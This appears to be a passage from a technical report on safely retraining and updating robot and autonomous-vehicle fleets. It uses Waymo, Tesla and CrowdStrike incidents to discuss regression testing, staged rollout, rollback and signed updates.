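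The existing features for priority vehicles hadn't caused this problem before, so it was a regression, and it came from an interaction between old and new parts of the software. Waymo didn't specify whether the new prediction method came from retraining on field data or from programmers. Retraining is plausible because predicting other road users is a typical use of a learned model, but the recall report doesn't confirm it.

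The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known failure was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued too early. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why more of its cars were passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars. On 2 December the company decided to file a recall, which covers releases from 20 August up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

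In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a Waymo passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, quoted the total of 19 when she asked Waymo, on behalf of NHTSA's defects office, whether it planned a recall. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, wrongly gave 19 as the number the district had reported after the update.

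Even the five incidents don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some cars may not have had it yet. Later incidents are better evidence. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) put the count at about two dozen by January. The count rose more slowly than the 1.5 a week in the district's letter, though school holidays explain part of the difference.

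On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the fix was adequate. According to NHTSA's entry, most of the reported incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* adds that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced the number of incidents per week. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year.

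Some of the later incidents also had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question of whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The investigation is still open. If that answer was the cause, the November fix could not have prevented the incident, because it corrected a different fault.

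Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, one of them directly behind the Waymo. Drivers copy one another, so human errors aren't fully independent either. But those five drivers shared no software that would repeat the error in Atlanta, where the school district counted six Waymo violations. The Austin bus had cameras that record cars passing its stop arms. Cities without such cameras could have had similar violations that nobody counted, so the concentration of reports in Austin doesn't show that the cars behaved differently there.

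### Tesla's braking fault

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent early-access customers a software release that included version 10.3 of "Full Self-Driving Beta". By the next morning, drivers were complaining of false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it and began sending a replacement on 25 October.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, Tesla blamed a software communication error. According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*, the error affected cars waking from Sentry Mode or from standby for Summon, both of which put a chip into a low-power state. The chip then lost a connection, and the car could register false speeds for other vehicles. Cars that were not waking from either mode could run the same release without trouble, so whether a car failed depended on the state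 it had been parked in, even though all the cars shared one policy.

Sources also differ on the number of cars, though not by enough to affect the argument. Electrek's *Tesla ‘recalls’ 11,704 vehicles over automatic emergency braking issue, already done over-the-air* (2021) gives the figure first announced, 11,704, while the regulator's summary, reproduced in Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, gives 11,728.

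### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists affected systems from two hardware generations, with production dates going back to March 2022. Waymo didn't connect the fault to any particular release, so the vehicles had probably shared it for years before one of them reached a flood that exposed it.

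Waymo clearly applied the three premises here, treating one event on one car as evidence about almost 3,800 cars. It had no earlier release to go back to, so it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. All affected cars had these restrictions the same day. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that Waymo was still developing the final fix as of 11 May. That month, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Restrictions based on forecasts and maps can't cover every street that might flood.

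The freeway fault was more obviously correlated. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. If those 13 events had fallen at random over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would have been about one in two million. This is only a rough guide, because Waymo mentioned other events and restricted freeway driving for part of that time.

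The shared policy and the roadworks both contributed to the clusters. Roadworks bring many cars to the same cones on the same night, and a badly marked closure can mislead human drivers in the same way. To separate the effect of the policy from that of the roadworks, an investigator would need to know how many human drivers entered the same closures.

Waymo said the Bay Area failures may have happened because the software didn't recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It isn't clear from either explanation whether field data were involved. The company updated the software between 16 and 29 June to correct both problems and to slow the cars down when they might be in a construction zone.

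On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pointed out that this happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May. The cause of the November incidents is not public. They may have involved the old gap or a new one, since construction zones vary widely in their signs, cones and vehicles, and a fix for some layouts may not work for others.

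### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymos stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, others stopped in the middle of junctions, and the company temporarily suspended its service.

Waymo's cars mostly behaved as designed during the power failure. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day.

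One car waiting half a minute for an answer is a nuisance, but when many cars ask at once, the waits can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute in total, and a power cut raises demand from 10 requests a minute to 60. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Each waiting car may also block others, which then need help too. A queue like this would explain how cars handled thousands of junctions and still caused jams.

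A cautious habit that is sensible in one car can be harmful when every car has it, so testing cars one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That explanation is reasonable, since human drivers were stuck too, but it leaves out the effect of a whole fleet sharing the same caution. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo responded by giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross affected junctions more decisively.

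### Fixes are shared too

A shared policy also lets one fix reach the whole fleet, which is the best argument in its favour. No single update can correct every human driver who misjudges school buses. Posky (2021) reported in *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* that six days after the faulty release, only 0.2% of affected Teslas, or about 23 cars, still lacked the fix.

Sharing a policy spreads both faults and repairs across a fleet, and the expected number of errors can still be lower than when robots learn separately. Suppose 3,000 robots learn separately, and 30 of them pick up a bad habit that causes one error a week each. If each shop notices and corrects its robot after three errors, there are 90 errors in total. Now suppose all 3,000 share a policy that has a 1% chance of learning the same habit. If it does, the fleet makes about 429 errors a day. The operator might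 notice within a day and need 12 more days to install a fix, for a total of about 5,600 errors. Given the 1% chance of this happening, the expected number of errors is 56, compared with 90 for separate learning.

In this example, the shared policy loses its advantage if finding and fixing the fault takes more than 21 days. Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus failure to updating the last car. Installation took only 12 of those days, and most of the rest went on noticing the pattern, finding the cause and deciding what to do. Wireless updates shorten only installation, and the school-bus and freeway incidents suggest that a quickly delivered fix can still be incomplete.

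An average also counts 5,600 errors in a fortnight the same as 5,600 spread over decades. That may be reasonable for spilt milk, but it isn't for stalled cars, because traffic can get around 30 of them but 3,000 at once would block ambulances.

The fastest fix for a whole fleet is often to stop the machines from doing something, as Waymo did with flooded roads. This works before anyone understands the cause, but it takes the service away from people the fault never affected. After California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, the company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

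## Testing an update before release

LWD sends new weights to its robots without testing them first, which is acceptable only because people stand by to take over. The fifty supermarkets have nobody standing by, so robots running a faulty version 8 would keep dropping milk until a shop complained.

Validating an update means testing the candidate release and the current one on the same cases to decide whether to switch. A candidate that performs well on average may still be a bad update. For example, it might shelve 94% of products correctly but break glass jars, which the current release doesn't.

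### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all $N$ test cases that flip this way:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for case $i$, the two $\hat{y}_i$ are the models' answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

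Suppose an operator tests both releases on 1,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but 40 cases newly fail.

| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old release right | 860 | 40 |
| Old release wrong | 80 | 20 |

The new release fixed 80 cases and broke 40, which is a negative flip rate of 4%. The net gain is about 3.7 standard errors above zero, so the average improvement is almost certainly real. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two other measures. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 860 of 900, or 96%. The other is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, here 20 of 60. Two-thirds of the mistakes that shop staff see from this release would therefore be ones the old release didn't make.

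Whether to release the update depends on what the 40 cases are. Even if Waymo's August 2025 release predicted other road users better on average, that average would not have revealed the problem with school buses.

Flips are harder to identify in robots, because the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a single release has a 94% chance of success on each of 1,000 cases and attempts them all twice, it will succeed the first time and fail the second on about 56 of them. An operator therefore has to run an important case many times with both releases before concluding that it has flipped.

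### Why retraining changes unrelated behaviour

A neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Write $f(x)$ for its output on input $x$. One small training step on a new example $x'$ with the correct output $y'$ changes the output for any other input by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,\big(y' - f(x')\big)\;\nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The last product measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights. Unless it is zero, learning about $x'$ also changes what the network does with $x$.

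Suppose a policy sets its grip height by adding one weight for "tall" and another for "shiny". Retraining takes 1 cm off each weight to lower the grip on tall, shiny cartons by 2 cm. The robot now also grips short, shiny yoghurt pots 1 cm lower, although the new data contained none. Mixing old recordings into the training set counteracts this, but only for the products in those recordings.

Negative flips can occur even when the data stays the same. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* cites earlier work that found many between models that differed only in their random starting weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips can also affect cases with high confidence, for instance when a model has learned a coincidence. An operator therefore can't test only the cases that were difficult for the old release.

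Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) found in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* that simply retraining on updated data introduces negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model classified correctly. Blending the old and new weights reduced these errors while keeping the gain in accuracy. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, so it doesn't show how often negative flips occur in robot policies.

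### Replay, regression suites and shadow running

Replay is the easiest check to run. The operator feeds recorded drives to both releases and compares their outputs. If the releases choose nearly the same path in 99.9% of 100,000 recorded minutes, reviewers can concentrate on the remaining 100 minutes. Replay can show that the new release misses a cyclist the old one detected, but not how a different manoeuvre would have ended, because the recorded traffic doesn't react. Once the new path is a few metres from the recorded one, the images no longer match what the cameras would capture. For a robot arm this happens almost immediately, since every image shows the gripper where the old policy put it.

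A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the operator runs on every candidate. Many of the tests are built from past failures, as Tesla's unit tests are, so the suite is good at catching known faults that return. But Waymo's school-bus problem was new in August 2025, and a suite made only of past failures might well have had no test for it. The suite should also include situations that earlier releases handled correctly and where a failure would be serious.

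A good policy with a 99% chance of passing each of 500 independent tests has only a 0.7% chance of passing them all. An operator that required a perfect score would therefore reject nearly every good release, or keep retraining until one passed by luck.

Running the candidate in shadow mode tests it on situations too recent to be in the stored recordings, such as this month's roadworks. Like replay, shadow mode can't show what the candidate's actions would have led to. The machine's computer must also be able to run two policies at once.

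### How well simulated scores predict real ones

In a simulator, the policy's actions affect what happens next. Engineers build a conventional simulator from physical rules and models of each object. A learned world model instead generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions.

World models have become good at ranking policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on real robots and in a video model. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in one simulated episode an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled another.

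*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated scores and a real-world leaderboard for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies couldn't react to the generated images. This makes it a weaker test of how a new release would behave in the simulator.

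Even with correlations this high, an operator can be unable to tell which of two releases is better. Suppose the true success rates of several policies have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between simulated and true success rates is then about 0.99. If a candidate is truly 2 points better than the current release, and the simulator's errors on the two are independent, it will still rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. Two similar releases may share some of the simulator's errors, which would make wrong rankings less common.

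The errors also don't all go in the same direction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made tasks look easier than they were, though the researchers ran only five real attempts per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that the world models it used for comparison sometimes showed failed grasps as successful. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

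In *PrimeSim* (2026), the new model ranked eight policies correctly and stayed within 7 points of the correct rate for each. A reference model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, which is a serious fault for an operator whose releases are all fairly good. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both used conventional simulators for the correct answers, so neither result shows how closely the scores match real-world performance.

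*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven world models and found that staying faithful to the robot's actions over a long episode mattered more than realistic images. Its main score depends on whether each simulated episode ended the same way as the real one. This is closer to what an operator needs to find negative flips than an average success rate, because a false success and a false failure cancel out in the average but both count as errors in this score.

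A simulator can also help find faults even if it doesn't predict how often they happen. The DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards. When told, "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then reproduced both faults on a real robot using props.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

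Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. They run the policy in $n$ scenes both in reality and in simulation, and in $N$ more scenes in simulation only. With $Y_i$ for the real result in scene $i$ and $f_i$ for the simulated one, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

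If the policy succeeds in 88% of all simulated scenes, and paired real and simulated trials show that the simulator overestimates success by 6 percentage points, the estimated real-world success rate is 82%.

The method saved only 20% to 25% of the real trials because the correction has its own uncertainty. If simulation and reality disagree in 12% of scenes, the variance of $Y_i - f_i$ is about 0.116, compared with 0.148 for the real results alone, so even unlimited simulation would save only about 21% of the real trials. A simulator has to predict individual outcomes well, not just averages, before it can replace much physical testing.

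### What physical trials can establish

CEL's developers tested their policy on two robots outside the training fleet. Such a test shows that a policy doesn't depend on the quirks of the robots that trained it, but it shows less about how the policy will perform at other sites. Two robots are also a small sample of a fleet. In the 96-robot run, two robots failed in most of their episodes, and a random pair would have had only a 4% chance of including either of them.

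CEL's final phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 5.9% for its failure rate. If the next release succeeded in 114 of 120, failures would have tripled from two to six, but two equally good releases would differ by at least that much about 28% of the time.

An operator would need about 1,100 trials of each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 98% to 96%. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, comparing the two releases on one task would take about 90 hours.

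An ordinary significance test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has that rate only if the results are checked once. Checking ten times at equal intervals, and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant, raises the rate to about 19%. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold at each check to keep the total false-positive rate within the chosen limit.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing two policies when each attempt either succeeds or fails. In one comparison, an earlier version from a training run folded a towel correctly in 56% of 50 attempts, and a later version from the same run did so in 92% of 50. The test distinguished them after about 20 attempts with each version. It could not distinguish two other policies, with success rates of 68% and 76%, after 100 attempts each.

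A newer method, N-SCORE, also uses partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give both policies a score from 0 to 1 in each trial and keep a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big]$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores in trial $n$, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. If $\xi$ stays at 0.5, $X$ grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves whenever the old policy succeeds and the new one fails. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20, and eight straight wins are enough to get there. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks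 the results.

N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. But partial credit is risky for release decisions, because a candidate update can score higher on average while finishing fewer tasks.

An inconclusive test doesn't show that two releases are equally good. To release a candidate as "no worse," an operator has to choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and run enough trials to rule out a larger drop.

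### Rare harms and the 3/n rule

No practical number of trials can rule out very rare harms. If a harmful event has probability $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 episodes in which a robot hurts nobody, the true rate could still be three injuries per 10,000 episodes.

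Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that autonomous vehicles would need millions or even billions of test miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their calculation that demonstrating a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 275 million miles without a death. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, that would take more than two and a half years, and strictly speaking, the count would restart with every retrained release.

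A test can also cover very little despite high total mileage. If a candidate meets only 30 stopped school buses in a million test miles and passes none illegally, its true failure rate at school buses could still be about 10%. Simulation and closed tracks can supply many more such encounters, but the reliability of the result then depends on how realistic the simulated or staged bus is.

### The safety case and what retraining reopens

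Since no single test is enough, an operator has to combine them in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For version 8 of the supermarket policy, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | After the next retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8 grips tall cartons reliably | Trials on robots outside the training fleet | Repeat the trials |
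| It handles other products no worse than version 7 | Paired trials and the regression suite | Repeat both, with any new products added |
| The arm can't press hard enough to injure anyone | Tests of a separate force limiter | Check that the tests cover the new movements |
| Simulated results predict results in shops | Paired real and simulated trials | Repeat a sample of the pairs |

The force limiter shows how a safety case can deal with harms too rare to measure. Nobody could run enough trials to show that the policy never pushes too hard, but engineers can test a simple limiter thoroughly, and retraining the policy doesn't change the limiter. The old tests may still not be sufficient for a new version of the policy. If they covered arm speeds up to half a metre per second and version 9 moves the arm faster, the limiter may react too late.

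The evidence about the simulator can go out of date in the same way, because it came from movements that earlier releases made. A new release may have learned a grip that the simulator models inaccurately.

Retraining only part of a policy can reduce the testing an update needs. During online training, Wang and colleagues froze the vision and language part of LWD's policy and changed only the part that generates movements. Evidence about what the frozen part recognises would still hold, but in any task the robot could respond differently to what it recognises.

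After retraining a component, an operator has to review it and recheck every claim about the components that receive its output, because an unchanged component may mishandle the new output, as happened in Waymo's school-bus recall. If rechecking those claims takes two weeks, the operator could still retrain every night, but could responsibly release only a few of the resulting policies.

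## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

A release that passes every test can still fail in the field, so operators usually use a staged rollout. They send the release first to a small share of the fleet, called the canary group, and then to larger shares, checking the results before each increase. A stopping rule, set in advance, specifies which results will halt the rollout. A rollback returns machines to the previous release. For example, version 8 of the supermarket policy might go to five shops for a week and then to all fifty, unless the five shops report more than a set number of broken items.

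In a staged rollout, the operator already intends to give the whole fleet version 8 and is looking for a reason to stop. Even if no reason turns up, version 8 may be no better than version 7. An experiment compares two releases in a similar way, but the operator starts without knowing which is better and keeps whichever wins.

A check for regressions in a new version can be designed like an experiment. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary tests at Netflix. A common design randomly assigns a small share of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one, so a busy evening affects both groups equally.

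### What operators document

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company gives safety-relevant software updates the same kind of analysis as its first driverless launch. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve a release and how to deploy it. The board plans how to phase the release in across the fleet and in each city, caps the fleet's mileage, and divides the permitted miles between cities. Waymo adds monitoring during the first phases to check whether the cars perform as predicted. The paper omits numerical targets, so outsiders can't judge how cautious the stages are.

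Carmakers have less control over timing, because owners decide when to install. Tesla drivers can choose "Advanced" to get releases early or "Standard" to wait until others have installed them, according to *Software Updates*, a page of the owner's manual. Tesla decides which cars get a release and when, based on factors that vary by release. The electric vehicle maker Rivian sent one 2025 update to employees before other owners (Electrek, 2025).

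Data on a later Rivian rollout come from Rivian Roamer, an outside tracker that covers only cars whose owners have linked them to it. Its *Rivian Software Update 2026.31.40* (2026) counted 56 cars offered the update on 4 September, five more over the next three days, and 170 on 8 September. This looks like a canary group followed by a pause, but the pause coincided with the Labor Day weekend.

AgiBot's research fleets worked without stages and relied on the people standing beside the robots.

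### What thirty cars can detect

Suppose an operator gives a release to 30 cars, less than 1% of the roughly 4,000 that Waymo had in service in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). At 150 miles a day each, they cover 4,500 miles a day. The old release causes a certain event, perhaps a minor collision, once every 100,000 miles, and the new one causes it three times as often. The canary group then averages 0.135 events a day, and the chance of at least one event in $t$ days is

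$$1 - e^{-0.135\,t}$$

The new release's chance of at least one event reaches 95% after about 22 days. But the old release would average 0.045 events a day in the same cars, giving it a 63% chance of at least one event over the same period. If the operator initially put the chance of the release being this bad at 10%, seeing at least one event should raise it only to about 14%, and seeing none should lower it to about 1.5%. Even so, by the 3/n rule, 100,000 miles without an event rule out only rates above about 3 per 100,000 miles.

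Telling the two releases apart by counting events takes longer. A rule that halts the rollout at the seventh event within 73 days would stop the bad release 86% of the time and a release no worse than the old one 5% of the time. A fleet of 4,000 cars would cover the miles driven in those 73 days in about 13 hours.

The small canary group limits the harm a bad release causes while people react, although it doesn't reduce the number of events needed to recognise the problem. If a fix took twelve days to install, as it did for Waymo's school-bus fault, the bad release would cause about 216 events in 4,000 cars during that time, but only one or two in the canary group.

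Staging works well for frequent, visible faults. If a release makes cars brake for no reason every 500 miles, 30 cars will do so a total of nine times on the first day. Drivers noticed the fault in Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 by the next morning.

Staged rollout works badly for rare faults and for situations that the canary group doesn't encounter. Waymo's school-bus release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known failure came only after that. Staging can also miss faults that appear only when many machines are involved at once. Thirty cars asking for help at dark traffic lights would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants, but thousands might have.

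### Getting more out of a small group

An operator can count near misses as well as collisions. If near misses are 100 times as common and rise in the same proportion, the canary group will average 4.5 a day with the old release and 13.5 with the bad one. Halting the rollout after nine near misses in a day would catch the bad release 92% of the time and stop a release as good as the old one 4% of the time. Waymo's predicted collision rate similarly combines real collisions, near-collisions and simulations of how events could have ended.

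Tracking near misses helps only if they rise along with the harm. A release that brakes earlier and harder could cause more abrupt stops but fewer collisions. A car that rolls smoothly past a stopped school bus is not counted as a near miss unless the definition covers that case.

Averages can hide faults too. Lindon and colleagues note that the average delay before a film starts can stay the same while very long delays become more common, so they compare the whole distribution. Similarly, a robot's average grip force might not change even if one grip in a thousand became strong enough to crush a jar.

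Operators should not wait for a seventh serious collision to satisfy a counting rule, because engineers can learn more from examining a single event than from a count. They can rerun the event in simulation with the old release, and if the old release avoids the collision, the new one has probably regressed. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments at Waymo and restricted active ones.

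Daily checks need a sequential test. For the 30 cars, a simple version multiplies the evidence by three after each event and reduces it by about 9% a day:

$$E = 3^{x}\, e^{-0.09\,t}$$

Here $x$ is the number of events by day $t$, and $E$ is how many times more probable those events are with the bad release than with the old one. If an operator halts the rollout when $E$ reaches 20, the chance of stopping a release that is no worse than the old one is at most 1 in 20, as with N-SCORE. Four events in two weeks are enough to reach this limit. On average, a release with three times the old event rate reaches it in about two months, and one with ten times the old rate reaches it in about nine days.

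A sequential test therefore saves the most time on the worst faults. But a test that stops only when it detects a fault could run forever if there is none, so Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

The formula assumes that the old release's event rate is known and steady, but a week of snow could raise the rate in every car. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents sequential tests that instead compare event counts from the old and new releases as they arrive. An operator could match each canary car with several cars on the old release that work in the same city at the same hours, so that snow affects both groups. The comparison cars remain exposed to any hazard the new release fixes, because they have to stay on the old one. Matching is harder when drivers volunteer for early updates, because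 they may drive differently from those who wait.

A first stage spread over varied places is more likely to include snow, school buses or unusual roadworks. But spreading 30 cars over ten cities puts only three in each. If the event rate tripled in just one city, the three cars there would need 222 days to have a 95% chance of at least one event.

Choosing difficult places also affects who bears the risk. Rivian's employees and Tesla owners who select "Advanced" have some say in going first, but a cyclist riding beside their cars has none. A first stage on streets with many schools would find school-bus faults sooner by exposing more children to them. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo doesn't divide its mileage to disfavour any location, but some city still has to go first. Rotating which city goes first would share the risk more fairly but make successive releases harder to compare.

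### An update that skipped the stages

Ordinary software provides a costly example of why updates should be staged. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that runs on companies' computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

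CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of file, which listed 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input and went past the end of its list. The automatic checker missed the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs.

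CrowdStrike already staged releases of the program itself. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), employees got new versions first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated the behaviour files as configuration data and did not stage them. The success of four earlier files of this type added to its confidence.

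A canary group would very probably have caught this fault, because it was frequent and obvious. CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In that time, an average of about 109,000 machines a minute received a file that would crash them. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files to successive groups of machines, with a waiting period and checks before each expansion.

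Robot fleets have similar files, such as maps, camera calibrations and lists of closed roads, which can change a machine's behaviour even when the policy stays the same. Updates to these files also need a staged rollout, but some are urgent. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all affected cars on the same day, and a week-long canary stage would have left most of the fleet unprotected. For an urgent change, a stage of a few minutes is probably better than none.

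Withdrawing the file also did not fix computers that had already crashed, because a rollback works only if the machine can still receive it. Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing machines by hand, and CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows installations back online on 29 July, ten days after the faulty release.

### Why rollback is harder for machines that move

Rolling back software is harder on a robot or a car than on a web server, which can return to its old version between two requests. A robot might be holding a glass jar when the rollback command arrives, and a car might be on a motorway. Tesla's cars install updates only while parked, and some updates take about 30 minutes, during which the car can't be driven. Automatic installation happens at 2 a.m. at the owner's home. A rollback delivered this way could take days to reach most cars.

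Operators therefore need a faster way to stop the harm. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and Smith, 2020) describes on-call engineers who can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour. Each car still has to reach a safe place before it stops, because stopping in a junction creates a new hazard.

A machine may not be able to return to an earlier release. If engineers changed the map format or recalibrated the cameras for version 8, version 7 could misread the maps or the camera images. Waymo's fleet also spans two generations of hardware, and a new vehicle may have no earlier release that supports its sensors. To keep rollback available, an operator has to test version 7 with version 8's maps and settings before sending out version 8.

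Rolling back can also restore a hazard that the new release fixed. Suppose version 8 stopped cars from entering flooded roads but made them brake needlessly. Returning to version 7 might be sensible in a dry week but dangerous in a storm. The operator could instead repair version 8, but a hurried repair is another untested release. Keeping the cars off certain roads until the repair is ready may be safer than either option.

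According to Tesla's manual, owners cannot go back to a previous software version, so a driver who dislikes a release has to wait for the next one. Tesla itself may still be able to restore an earlier version.

### Signed updates and old versions

Preventing attackers from replacing a release can make rollback harder too. Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle updates, divides the signing of update records between four roles:

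- **Root** distributes and revokes the keys used to check all four roles.
- **Targets** signs the details used to verify each file, such as its size and a cryptographic fingerprint.
- **Snapshot** signs a record of which files the operator released together.
- **Timestamp** signs a record of whether anything new is available.

Dividing the roles limits the damage from a stolen key. Someone who stole only the Timestamp key could not make a car accept an altered policy, because the Targets signature would not match. The Snapshot record helps a car avoid combining an old policy with a new map when the two were not meant to be used together.

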